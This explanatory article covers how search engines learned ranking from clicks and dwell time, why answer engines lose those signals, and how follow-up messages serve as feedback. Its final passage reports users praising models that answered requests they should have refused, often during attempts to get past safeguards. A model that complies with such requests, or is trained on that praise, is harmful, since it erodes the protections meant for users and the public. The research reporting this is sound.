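# Training answer engines when users no longer click: which feedback signals remain

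## How clicks and dwell time trained search engines

A search engine finds documents that might match a query and puts them in order. The ordering is the hard part, because thousands of pages can contain the same words and most people look only at the first few results. Engineers do much of the ordering with a ranking model, a program that scores each candidate document for the query so that the engine can sort them. The field that builds these models is called learning to rank. The models learn from examples of better and worse results, and for more than twenty years a large share of those examples has come from watching people search.

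Implicit feedback is evidence about quality that researchers infer from users' ordinary behavior, without asking them for a judgment. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating, and users seldom give it. On a search engine, the main implicit signals are clicks on results and dwell time, which is how long the user stays on a page.

An answer engine retrieves documents as a search engine does, but it replies with a written answer, usually with citations, instead of a list of links. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini can both work this way. Someone who has read the answer often has no reason to open a source, and a session without a click provides no data for training methods that rely on clicks. Whether other signals can replace clicks depends on what information clicks supplied and how much correction they needed, since clicks are misleading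 when taken at face value.

### What a search log holds

In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, the Cornell computer scientist Thorsten Joachims (2002) treated each log entry as a query, the ranking the engine showed, and the set of links the user clicked. Recording this takes almost no effort. The links on his results page pointed to an intermediate server, which logged the query's ID and the chosen address, then forwarded the user to the page.

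The 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia), lists what the company's click data includes: which results a user clicks, whether and how quickly the user comes back to the results page, how long the pointer hovers over a result, and how the user scrolls. A quick return suggests that the page disappointed the user.

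Search engines usually calculate dwell time from the same log by subtracting timestamps. In *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014) used ten days of logs from a large commercial engine and measured the time between one click and the next click or query. This method doesn't observe reading directly, and if the user clicks a result and never comes back, the log has no second timestamp from which to calculate dwell time. Estimates also vary depending on whether dwell time is measured on the client or the server, as Kim, Awadallah and colleagues (2014) discuss in *Comparing Client and Server Dwell Time Estimates for Click-Level Satisfaction Prediction*.

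To turn a log into training data, an engineer represents each query and document pair as a list of numbers called features. One feature might be the number of words the query shares with the page's title, and another the length of the web address. Clicks provide the labels that the model is trained to predict. In the simplest method, clicked results are labeled relevant and unclicked ones irrelevant, and training pushes the scores of the first group above those of the second. Most research on click data is about why this method fails.

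### Why a click is a comparison

Joachims began with data from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. Its operators had tried three ranking functions on roughly 1,400 queries. People who judged the rankings found them substantially different in quality, yet the average position of a clicked link was between 6.0 and 6.3 for all three. If clicks measured quality on a fixed scale, the better function should have drawn clicks nearer the top. Joachims explained that people scan only about the first ten links and click the most promising of those, so they would not see a far better page at rank 200.

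A click therefore gives information about the results the user saw and skipped. In Joachims's example, a user searched for "support vector machine" and clicked links 1, 3 and 7. A user who reads from the top must have seen link 2 before clicking link 3, so they probably preferred link 3 to link 2. By the same reasoning, they preferred link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6, which makes five preferences from three clicks. The click on link 1 yields no preference because nothing ranked above it, and the clicks give no evidence about links 8 to 10.

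He then built a learning method that could take such pairs as input, the Ranking SVM. (A support vector machine, or SVM, is a method that looks for the set of weights that separates examples by the widest margin.) Each document's score is a weighted sum of its features, and each preference becomes a constraint on the weights:

score(link 3) ≥ score(link 2) + 1 − ξ

The slack term ξ is zero when the model satisfies the preference by a comfortable margin and grows as the model violates it. Training keeps both the total slack and the weights small, and keeping the weights small guards against fitting noise. Slack makes the problem easy to solve, whereas there is no known efficient way to find the weights that violate the fewest preferences.

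About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used the resulting engine, which pooled and re-ranked results from Google and four other services. After 260 queries with at least one click, Joachims trained the model and compared it with Google by interleaving. This method merges two rankings into one list so that, however far down the page users read, they have seen nearly the same number of links from each. Over 88 queries, users clicked more of the learned ranking's links on 29 and more of Google's on 13, with the rest tied or without clicks. The difference is significant, but it comes from one small group whose shared interests the model had learned. For example, it gave extra weight to pages from CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers. The model also relied on Google's results, since a place in Google's top ten was among its strongest features. The experiment showed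 that a few hundred clicked queries could tune an existing engine to its users, but not that the engine would beat Google for other people.

All of this assumed that people read results from the top. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tested that assumption with an eye tracker in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. Students used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, while the tracker recorded where they looked. They read roughly from top to bottom. They looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first one far more.

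That last finding could mean that Google's first result was better, or that users trusted whatever Google put first. To find out, the researchers intercepted the results and, without telling participants, showed one group Google's normal order, another the top two results swapped, and a third the whole list reversed. Separate judges rated the results without knowing their positions. In the normal order, when the judges preferred the first link, users who clicked only one of the top two chose the first 19 times out of 20. When the judges preferred the second link, users still chose the first 5 times out of 7. With the top two swapped, users chose the top link 10 times out of 17 when the judges preferred the one below it. The researchers called this preference for the top link trust bias.

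Users adapted to the reversed list by clicking less often and lower down, with the average position of their clicks moving from 2.66 to 4.03. But they also chose worse pages. When they clicked in the top five, the chosen results had an average place of 3.27 in the judges' ordering, compared with 2.67 in the other conditions. A click is therefore weaker evidence that a result is good when the results around it are poor, and the log doesn't record the quality of those results.

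The results of these manipulations come from only 16 participants with usable eye recordings in that phase, all of them students, with five in each altered condition. The preference rule has firmer support because the researchers could also check it on the larger first phase. Preferences of the form "the clicked link beats the links skipped above it" matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule still matched the judges 83.0% of the time when the ranking was reversed.

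A rival rule, that a clicked link beats the unclicked one just below it, scored even higher in the first phase, at 84.1%, but that figure overstates the rule's merit because it mostly repeats the order Google had already chosen. Even a user who blindly clicked the first link every time would have given the rule a score of 62.4%. Its score fell to 70.0% when the list was reversed. Joachims and colleagues regarded the skip-above preferences as more useful for learning because each one contradicts the engine's ranking. In *Query Chains*, Radlinski and Joachims later drew preferences from sequences of reworded queries, because people often search several times for the same thing.

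### Dwell time and the 30-second rule

Users choose which result to click based on a title and a few lines of summary, before reading the page. Dwell time, which is how long they then stay on the page, gives some evidence of whether it satisfied them. Under a common rule of thumb, engineers count a click as satisfied if the user stays at least 30 seconds and discard the rest as mistakes or disappointments. They have used the remaining clicks to re-rank results and to expand queries with related words.

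The 30-second rule applies one threshold to every page and every reader, but people spend longer on difficult text whether or not it helps them. Kim and colleagues gave two cases from their data that the rule gets wrong. A user who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" stayed 55 seconds on a difficult medical page, and human assessors labelled the click dissatisfied. Another user, who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parmesan, stayed 19 seconds on an easy page and found what they wanted.

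The same researchers then sorted about 90,000 clicks by topic and reading difficulty and fitted a curve to the dwell times of satisfied and dissatisfied users in each group. A click became more typical of a satisfied user at about 160 seconds for easy pages, 175 for moderate ones and over 200 for difficult ones. The threshold was around 210 seconds for technical-help searches about computer companies and much lower for shopping. A classifier that used these curves predicted satisfaction better than one that used raw dwell time.

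Replacing the 30-second threshold with 160 seconds would be a mistake, though. The researchers had no satisfaction labels for so many clicks, so they counted a click as dissatisfied if the user then reworded the query, a method they called a crude estimate. They also balanced the sample to hold equal numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied clicks, whereas 82.8% of clicks in their human-labelled sample were satisfied before balancing. When most clicks are satisfied, a much shorter stay is enough to make satisfaction more likely than not. The lasting result is that the threshold depends on the page.

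Asking users directly gives another figure. *Explicit In Situ User Feedback for Web Search Results* collected thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from people who had clicked a result and then pressed the back button, and found that a dwell time of 87 seconds divided satisfying from unsatisfying results. The sample leaves out everyone who found the answer and never went back, so this figure too describes only some users. *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* found that satisfied users behave differently from person to person, and that a model fitted to the individual searcher predicts satisfaction more accurately than a single model for everyone.

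### Position bias and inverse propensity weighting

Every skip-above preference contradicts the order on the screen, so a model trained only on these preferences tends to reverse the ranking. Joachims countered this in 2002 by adding 50 artificial preferences for each clicked document, each ranking that document above another candidate picked at random. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) replaced such fixes with a correction from causal inference.

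The target of the correction is position bias, the tendency of higher-placed results to draw more views and clicks whatever their quality. The tool is the propensity, which *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) defines as the probability that the user observes a document at a given rank. In the simplest model a user clicks a result exactly when they have examined it and found it relevant, and the chance of examining it depends only on its rank:

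click rate = (probability of examining that rank) × (probability that the result is relevant)

Dividing a result's click rate by its propensity, the probability that a user examines it, recovers its relevance. Suppose an engine shows a page of results 1,000 times, and the result at rank 1 gets 200 clicks while the result at rank 3 gets 120. Every user examines rank 1, but only 40% get as far as rank 3. The estimated relevance is therefore 0.20 / 1.0 = 0.20 for the first result and 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.30 for the third, so the third is more relevant despite getting fewer clicks.

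| Position | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Share of users who examine it | Click rate | Corrected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 200 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 ÷ 1.00 = 0.20 |
| Rank 3 | 120 | 40% | 0.12 | 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 0.30 |

The third result should rank above the top one, even though the top one gets far more clicks. Only 400 people looked at the third result, but 120 of them (30%) chose it, compared with 20% of those who saw the top result.

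In training, the correction takes the form of a weight on each click. A click at rank 3 counts 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times and a click at rank 1 counts once. To judge a candidate ranking system S from old logs, Joachims and colleagues compute

estimated loss of S = (1/n) × Σ (rank that S gives the clicked result ÷ propensity of the rank where the user saw it)

where n is the number of queries and the sum runs over all clicks. A good system puts clicked results near the top, so a lower total is better. The estimate comes out right on average for a simple reason. A relevant result that users examine with probability p enters the sum only a fraction p of the time, but with weight 1/p when it does, and p × 1/p = 1. Unclicked results never enter the sum, so nobody has to decide whether the user rejected them or overlooked them. This is inverse propensity weighting, and it works on single clicks, even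 for queries that only one person ever types.

The first condition for the guarantee is that the engineer knows the propensities. The log does not show what people looked at, so estimating them takes an experiment. For a small share of searches, the engine swaps the top result with the one at, say, rank 3. The document is the same in both places, so a change in its click rate has to come from the position. If it gets 200 clicks per 1,000 showings at rank 1 and 80 at rank 3, the propensity at rank 3 is 40% of that at rank 1. Relative values are enough, because multiplying every propensity by the same constant does not change the comparison between systems.

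Errors in the propensities affect the corrected relevance. If 60% of users had examined rank 3 in the example, its corrected relevance would have been 0.12 ÷ 0.60 = 0.20, a tie. In simulations, Joachims and colleagues found that overestimating a small propensity did little harm and still beat ignoring the bias, but underestimating it could do damage because it gives a few clicks far too much weight.

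Users must also have some chance of seeing each relevant result. A document that the engine never displayed has a propensity of zero, so it has no clicks to reweight. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) addresses this problem. The propensity must also depend only on things the engineer can observe. If impatient users look at fewer results and want different pages from other users, and the engineer can't identify them from the log, dividing by the propensity no longer cancels the bias.

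Stray clicks are less of a threat. They shift the estimates without changing which system comes out best, as long as people who examine a result are more likely to click it when it is relevant and the error rates are the same at every rank. Trust bias violates the second condition because it makes users more likely to click a poor result when it is ranked first. Some of that result's clicks then come from its position, even among people who examined it, and dividing by a single number cannot remove them. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proposes an affine correction, which subtracts an estimate of those clicks before dividing.

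In a simulation built on queries that human judges had rated for Yahoo, a model that ignored position bias stopped improving, even with five times the data. A model that corrected for the bias kept improving and approached the performance of one trained on the complete human ratings. With little data, the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one, because a few heavily weighted clicks made its estimates unstable. Capping the weights helps in that case but lets some bias back in. The researchers also tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. They swapped results for seven days to estimate the propensities, then trained a model on about 7,200 clicks from three weeks of use. It significantly outperformed the engine's hand-tuned ranking. *Improving Web Search Ranking by Incorporating User Behavior Information* (Agichtein, Brill and Dumais) had reported an earlier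 and much larger test, across 3,000 queries and 12 million interactions with a popular web search engine, in which behaviour data significantly improved the order of the top results.

### Navboost, and why clicks were so useful

The 2023 trial that led to the Google ruling documented how Google used this data. Navboost is one of the signals that Google combines to rank results. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, described it as a system that memorises which documents users clicked after which queries and detects when many different queries lead people to the same document. Google trained it on 18 months of user data until 2017, and on 13 months after that. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that 13 months of Google's user data equal more than 17 years of data on Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

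Later Google systems such as RankEmbed used about a billion examples, compared with up to a trillion for older signals, and could generalise to queries with missing click data. They still learned partly from user data. At the time of the trial, Google was adding signals from large language models alongside Navboost, which it had not replaced. Google still found click data useful even though it had some of the best language models in the world. This evidence dates from 2023, so it does not establish how Google ranks pages now.

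Search engines relied on clicks partly because clicks were plentiful. Every search produces a log entry whether or not anyone intends to train on it, and Google was handling nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals together. The data also costs almost nothing to collect, apart from storage and processing. The alternative is to pay trained assessors, who have to guess what a stranger meant by two or three words and cannot practically label searches through someone's private files. Users know what they meant, and since they click to find what they want, they have little reason to misreport, except in cases of click fraud.

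Clicks are also current. When a name enters the news, the pages people choose for it can change within hours, long before an assessor rates them or a language model is retrained. The court found that systems like Navboost could still beat language models at keeping results fresh.

The hardest property of a click to replace is that it belongs to one document. Much of machine learning struggles with credit assignment, working out which step or document caused a good or bad result. With a click log, most of that work is already done. When the user in Joachims's example clicked link 7, the log recorded the query, the link's address and the links above it. From those, an engineer could tell that the user preferred link 7 to four of the links above it, and which four they were.

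## What an answer engine no longer records

An answer engine still runs searches, but a program now writes the queries and reads the results. The user sees only the finished text, so most of the actions that the log used to record never happen. *NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes collecting feedback at each stage, compares this process with conventional search. One of its examples is the request "Plan a trip to attend SIGIR 2025" (SIGIR is an annual conference on information retrieval).

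### From question to answer

Someone planning that trip with a search engine has to split up the task. They might search for the venue, then for flights, then for hotels near the venue, and reword any search that went badly. The search engine logs every query, and a reworded query suggests that the previous results failed. In an answer engine, a language model splits the request into sub-queries. Engineers can log those too, but they reflect only the model's prediction of what the user needed, and the user usually can't correct them.

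The engine then retrieves text for each sub-query, matching on keywords and meaning as a search engine does. It typically fetches passages about a paragraph long instead of whole pages. Users don't scroll through these candidates, so the engine can't record how far they looked. Search engines could log this when users who disliked the first few results scrolled further or tried the second page.

Answer engines lose the most feedback about ranking. A search engine shows its ranking to users, who judge the order when they skip link 2 and click link 3. An answer engine ranks passages to choose which ones go into the language model's input. If the second passage is useless, the model may ignore it or copy its mistake, but no person has compared it with the third.

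The model also reads the pages for the user. Searchers used to open a hotel's page, stay or come straight back, open another, and put the facts together themselves, which gave the engine a separate dwell time for most of the pages they opened. Now the engine can time only how long the user spends reading an answer that mixes several sources.

Finally, the engine adds citations to the answer and displays it, usually with like and dislike buttons and sometimes with a comment box. A click on a citation still gives feedback on a single page, while the buttons and comments give feedback on the whole answer.

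The operator of an answer engine can still log every sub-query, passage and ranking-model score. These logs record what the software did, but contain no person's opinion of any step.

### How far clicking has fallen

A zero-click search is one that ends without the user opening any website. Such searches were common well before AI answers. *In 2026, Less than One Third of Google Searches* (2026), from the audience-research software company SparkToro, estimates the US share at 68.01% for January to April 2026, up from 60.45% in 2024. The earlier estimates are 49% for 2019 and about 45% for 2016. Google introduced AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of many results pages, only in 2024, but it had been showing snippets and other extracts on the results page for years before that.

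The long trend is believable, but the exact figures are uncertain. The 2016 and 2019 numbers come from the Jumpshot panel, the 2024 number from Datos and the 2026 number from Similarweb, so some of the rise may come from the change of panel. SparkToro itself calls the comparison "a bit of apples and oranges". *What 13 Billion Google Searches Reveal About Zero-Click Behavior* (Dombrowski, 2026) also used Datos, with 9.1 million users in several countries between October 2024 and December 2025. It found that nearly half of searches ended without a click, though the rate varied widely by country, device and type of query.

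SparkToro counts a visit to Google Maps or YouTube as a click, but counts a search followed by another search as no click. The share of searches followed by another search rose 7.2 points between 2024 and 2026, so a good part of the increase in no-click searches may be people searching again. Those repeat searches still provide a training signal, because a second query can show that the first one failed.

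Google says the total number of clicks is stable, which could be true even if clicks per search are falling, as long as people search more. Search Engine Journal pointed out that Google has not published the data. If Google is right, it has as many clicks to learn from as before, but they come from a narrower set of searches, those that the results page could not answer.

Comparing searches within one panel gives a better idea of how AI answers affect what users do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on 68,879 distinct Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had installed tracking software. In April the researchers reran the searches to see which produced an AI summary (18% did). They treated the next address in each person's browsing record as that person's next action. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages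 with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. When there was a summary, they clicked a source cited in it on 1% of visits. They ended the session, meaning they left the browser for at least five seconds, on 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without.

The two groups of searches were different to begin with. Google produced a summary for 60% of queries that began with a question word but for only 8% of queries of one or two words. Many very short queries are the name of a website, and someone who types one will click regardless of what else is on the page. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), the Pew researchers addressed this problem with a regression that accounted for the length and form of the query and for each person's own habits. For a short query that wasn't a question, an AI Overview was associated with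 roughly half the odds of a click and about 60% higher odds of ending the session. For question queries, the odds of ending the session were only about 18% higher, partly because people who ask questions tend to stop there anyway. The researchers made no causal claim, since people who see an overview may still differ in ways the regression missed.

An experiment removes that doubt. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the US and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension deleted AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure. Because the extension also detected the overviews it deleted, the researchers could compare like with like:

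| Type of search | Clicks to outside sites per search, overview shown | Same, overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google put an overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Google put an overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The last row is a check on the method, since the extension had nothing to delete in those searches, and clicking hardly differed. Across all searches with an overview, 72% had no outside click when people saw the overview, compared with 54% when they didn't. The whole effect came from the top row, which covers more than 80% of overviews. However, Google chose where to put each overview, so the researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from position and how much from the kind of query.

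The largest losses were at the first three results, which also had the most click data and are where it is most important to check the engine's ranking. In surveys afterwards, people who had lost the overviews were as satisfied with their searches as people who had kept them.

Wikipedia's traffic is consistent with this. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports a fall of about 15% in traffic to English articles, citing a study that compared them with the same articles in other languages, where readers presumably saw no overviews.

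Google's AI Mode replaces the results page with a conversation. Stephanie Wang and colleagues studied it in *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*, a randomized experiment from August 2026 with 1,100 people using Google in their everyday browsing. According to *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026), removing all AI features raised the click-through rate by 8.8 percentage points, while restricting people to AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points. The AI Mode condition lasted a week, according to *Studie* (Dobler, 2026), a report for a German web magazine.

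The people restricted to AI Mode also trusted Google's information less, reported lower satisfaction and complained that they had trouble reaching particular websites. Their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points. An engineer who took each missing click as a sign of satisfaction would have misread many of these sessions. Agarwal and Sen also had an AI Mode group, and among those who stayed in it, clicks fell to 0.36 per search against 0.53, as PPC Land reported. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because so many people dropped out or bypassed the extension. AI Mode accounted for only 0.34% of Google searches in early 2026 in SparkToro's data, so it can't explain much of the 68%.

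ChatGPT never had a results page, and few of its sessions lead to a visit to an outside site. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) reconstructed 409,133 ChatGPT sessions and 61.7 million Google queries from the desktop browsing records of US households between October 2024 and July 2025. Users visited at least one outside site after 5.4% of the ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of the Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link out of it, compared with 9.6% for Google.

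The units differ. A ChatGPT session can contain several questions, which makes 5.4% a generous figure, but it can also be a request for help with an email, where nobody would expect a link. An attempt to adjust for the task, using the other sites a household visited within fifteen minutes, hardly changed the gap. The gap also matters more each year. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

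### The click that survives

A citation click is a click on a source link inside or beside a generated answer. It is the only remaining action that connects a user to a single document, so it seems like the natural replacement for the click on a search result.

Citation clicks are rare, at 1% of visits in Pew's data, but some sites get many more of them. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of the AI features to see how much traffic it would lose. That is one site's estimate, but it suggests that citation clicks may be common enough to learn from in some parts of the web and almost absent in others.

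Shi and colleagues could not see what people had asked ChatGPT, but the browsing around each session gives some idea of who clicks. When the household was mostly visiting programming sites, 13.6% of ChatGPT sessions led to an outside visit, compared with 12.9% around academic research and 9.5% around consumer brand sites. A programmer may want the full documentation or the tool itself, a researcher has to check a source before citing it, and a shopper can't complete a purchase in the answer. Someone looking for a date or a definition already has it in the answer. Sessions surrounded by reference sites had one of the lowest rates, although people used ChatGPT relatively often in that setting.

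Doubt is another reason to click. A reader who finds a claim surprising may open the source to check whether it supports the claim. But citations can also remove the doubt even if the reader never opens them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that including references significantly increased people's trust in AI search results.

These motives have different implications for training. The programmer who opens the documentation may be following a good recommendation or looking for a parameter that the answer left out. Both visits produce the same log entry, and dwell time doesn't distinguish them, since the programmer may read for several minutes in either case.

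The more serious trouble is with the sources nobody clicks. On a results page, people had to open a page to get what was in it, so a useful page tended to collect clicks. An answer engine extracts the useful part and shows it to them. The click model behind inverse propensity weighting had two factors, whether the user examined a result and whether it was relevant. For a cited source it needs at least a third:

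click rate = (probability of noticing the link) × (probability that the source is relevant) × (probability that the reader still wants something from it after reading the answer)

Suppose an answer about the conference trip cites two hotel pages. Both are relevant, and 200 out of 1,000 readers notice each link. The answer gives the first hotel's price and distance from the venue, taken from its page, and only 5% of those who notice the link still open it. For the second hotel, the answer can report only that prices vary, because the page doesn't list them, and 30% open the link. The first page gets 10 clicks and the second gets 60. Dividing each page's click rate by the 20% of readers who noticed its link gives scores of 0.05 and 0.30, so the page that gave a price scores one-sixth as high as the page that didn't. A retriever, the component that finds and ranks documents, would learn from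 these clicks to prefer pages that leave readers unsatisfied.

Correcting for the third factor would require knowing what each reader still wanted after finishing the answer, which the log doesn't contain. Swapping the positions of the links would show how often people notice each link, but not why they click it.

Position bias is also stronger in an answer engine than in a list of ten results. Chapekis and colleagues report that in the spring of 2025, an AI Overview on a desktop highlighted at most three sources, with a button to show the rest. On a phone, it might display none until the user tapped "Show more". Passages that shaped the answer but weren't cited can't get clicks, so reweighting can't correct for the bias against them.

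A missing click is no easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues list three possibilities: the answer satisfied the user, the user gave up, or the user visited the site but the browser didn't record where they came from. The third could happen if, for instance, the user read a hotel's name in the answer and typed it into another tab.

### One complaint, sixteen decisions

That leaves feedback on the answer as a whole, which makes it hard to tell which step made the answer good or bad. Click logs mostly avoided this credit-assignment problem. Suppose the engine splits the trip request into three sub-queries, for the venue, the flights and the hotels, and gives the language model four passages for each. The user sees that the hotel in the plan is an hour from the conference and presses the dislike button.

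The engine has one label for at least 16 decisions, since it chose three sub-queries and twelve passages and then wrote one answer (3 + 12 + 1 = 16). This count leaves out the order of the passages, the choice of which ones to cite, and each sentence of the answer.

As Dai and colleagues point out, dissatisfaction with the final answer doesn't show which stage caused it. The model may have searched for hotels in the city instead of hotels near the venue. A passage about the venue may have described the previous year's conference. Or all twelve passages may have been correct, and the model confused two addresses while writing. It's also possible that every step went well and the user thought the hotel was too expensive.

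The dislike does little to narrow down which decisions were wrong. If each of the 16 decisions is either right or wrong, there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations, and a justified complaint rules out only the one in which every decision was right. By contrast, the three clicks in Joachims's example produced five preferences, each between two specific pages.

A written complaint makes the cause of a bad answer easier to find. If the user types that the hotel is too far from the venue, the flight search and its four passages probably didn't cause the problem, which reduces the possible causes from sixteen to eleven. Someone still has to work out which of the eleven it was, either by hand or with another model that reads the whole record.

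The simplest automatic method is to divide the blame evenly, so that each decision gets one-sixteenth of it. If one passage caused the error, this method wrongly penalizes the other fifteen decisions. Likewise, when a user likes an answer, the method also credits passages that the model ignored and false ones that happened not to matter.

Some of these errors average out over many sessions, because a bad passage that appears in many answers, each time with different passages, will draw more complaints than the others do. But this takes a lot of traffic. If a passage spoils every answer it appears in and one unhappy user in fifty complains, the engine will use it in about fifty answers, on average, before the first complaint, which will count equally against fifteen other decisions. Passages on popular subjects can appear in that many answers quickly, but a passage that answers an obscure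 question may never do so. On a search engine, one click from one person was enough to single out the page.

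## What follow-up messages reveal about an answer

A follow-up is the message a user sends after an answer. Search engine users who disliked the results could only type another query or go elsewhere. An answer engine accepts whole sentences, so users can write what was wrong with the answer. Even a follow-up as blunt as "that's wrong" counts as implicit feedback, because nobody asked the user to rate the answer.

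The log only has to contain the question, the answer and the next message. Turning that message into a label is harder, because a person or a model has to read it and determine whether it is about the answer.

### Five kinds of feedback

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) defines feedback as any part of a user's message that refers to the model's last response, and divides it into four kinds of complaint and one of praise. To see how common each kind was, one of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and 25 language models. After the researchers removed conversations that were offensive or not in English, 223 remained. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in total. The table applies the categories to someone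 who has asked an answer engine for hotels near a conference.

| Kind of follow-up | Example | Cases out of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Hotels within walking distance of the SIGIR venue" | 37 |
| Asks for something the answer should have included | "How far is each one from the venue?" | 24 |
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, that's last year's venue. This year it's at the congress center." | 18 |
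| Points out an error without correcting it | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Praises the answer | "Perfect, thanks." | 9 |

Some follow-up messages are more useful to an engineer than others. A correction supplies part of the right answer, while "that's wrong" only marks the answer as bad. A rephrased request may contain no complaint, so only someone who can see the earlier message will notice that the user is asking for the same thing again.

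Suppose the user instead asks for the fastest way from the airport to the venue. The question is about the next part of the trip and doesn't refer to the hotels, so this scheme doesn't count it as feedback. By contrast, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which labels developers' messages to an AI assistant, treats a smooth continuation as satisfaction, although its example begins with "Perfect", which is praise in itself. It treats an unrelated question as impossible to judge.

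It seems safer not to count these messages, because people often let mistakes pass. For comparison, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used 100 chatbot conversations from 2019, in which annotators had found 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback.

### How often people comment on an answer

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, a log of conversations that people shared in exchange for free use of GPT models. More than half of these messages contained feedback. In WildChat, it appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onward.

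Two of the researchers independently labeled about half of the conversations. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for the exact category.

These shares are too high to apply to conversations in general. The LMSYS sample included only conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so the count there was bound to be high. The WildChat sample was random but had only 34 conversations. The earlier figure of 77 conversations in 223, or about 35%, is a better guide to how many multi-turn chats contain any feedback.

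Praise was rare in both studies. Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched the whole LMSYS collection automatically and found about 15 complaints for every piece of praise. They suggest that users have more reason to correct a model than to thank it, because only a correction may get them a better answer. Counting praise and complaints is therefore a poor way to judge the average quality of answers.

### Finding feedback automatically

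A million conversations are too many for people to read, so researchers use language models to label the feedback. They report the model's precision (the share of flagged messages that really are feedback) and recall (the share of real feedback that the model flags). In the 223 conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues' model flagged 134 cases, of which 58 were correct, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%.

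Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples for GPT-4o-mini, which then detected feedback in full conversations with 61% precision and 36% recall. If 100 messages contained feedback, it would find 36 of them and raise about 23 false alarms. On short excerpts it reached 100% precision and 69% recall, but every excerpt ended in a feedback message, so there was little chance of a false alarm.

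*WildFeedback* (2024) reports better figures for GPT-4, which detected signs of satisfaction with precision and recall of about 73%. Its accuracy was 91.7%, but accuracy overstates how well a model detects these signs when most messages contain none, because it also counts the messages the model correctly ignores.

All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones interpret text better. But the scores only measure whether a model agrees with people other than the user who read the same text. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested whether the text shows what the user felt. They used 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the responses that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the messages followed such a response. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall, compared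 with 17.8% for random guessing. A much smaller model trained on the data reached 33%.

Adding the preceding answer to GPT-5.1's input lowered its score to about 20%. The researchers suspect this was partly because the model misclassified natural changes of topic as displeasure. The dataset is small, and a stronger model might do better, but some messages are ambiguous. One user who had asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop replied only "SHORTER". That user was dissatisfied, but a satisfied user who wanted a second version to compare could have typed the same thing.

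A user's next message helps predict whether the answer satisfied them. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) compared satisfaction classifiers with and without that message. On a dataset whose users had to write feedback when a reply was bad, including it raised balanced accuracy from about 75% to 95%. On data from a deployed system, where users could write what they liked, the gain was much smaller, from about 65 to 71 on a related score. The smaller gain is closer to what developers of an answer engine could expect.

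### Whose feedback it is, and what it is about

The first bias is selection, because only people who continue the conversation can send a follow-up. People who got what they needed and left send none, and neither do people who gave up. About two-thirds of the LMSYS conversations ended after a single reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' automatic search flagged feedback in 115,312 of the million conversations (11.5%), a count that includes false alarms.

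Users who send a follow-up are probably different from those who leave. They may be more patient, have more at stake, or expect that complaining will help. Engineers can estimate click propensity by swapping results, but no similar swap shows how likely a given user is to complain. Product design also affects the number of follow-ups, since an engine that ends its answers with a question will collect more of them whether or not the answers are good.

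Praise is also a biased signal. Liu and colleagues used an automatic tool to score the toxicity of user prompts, taking a thousand prompts of each type from each log. Prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When the researchers read some of them, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers came from attempts to get around the model's safeguards, where users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A system that rewarded every praised answer would reward some of these too. The pattern depends on the users, though. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were of higher quality than average.

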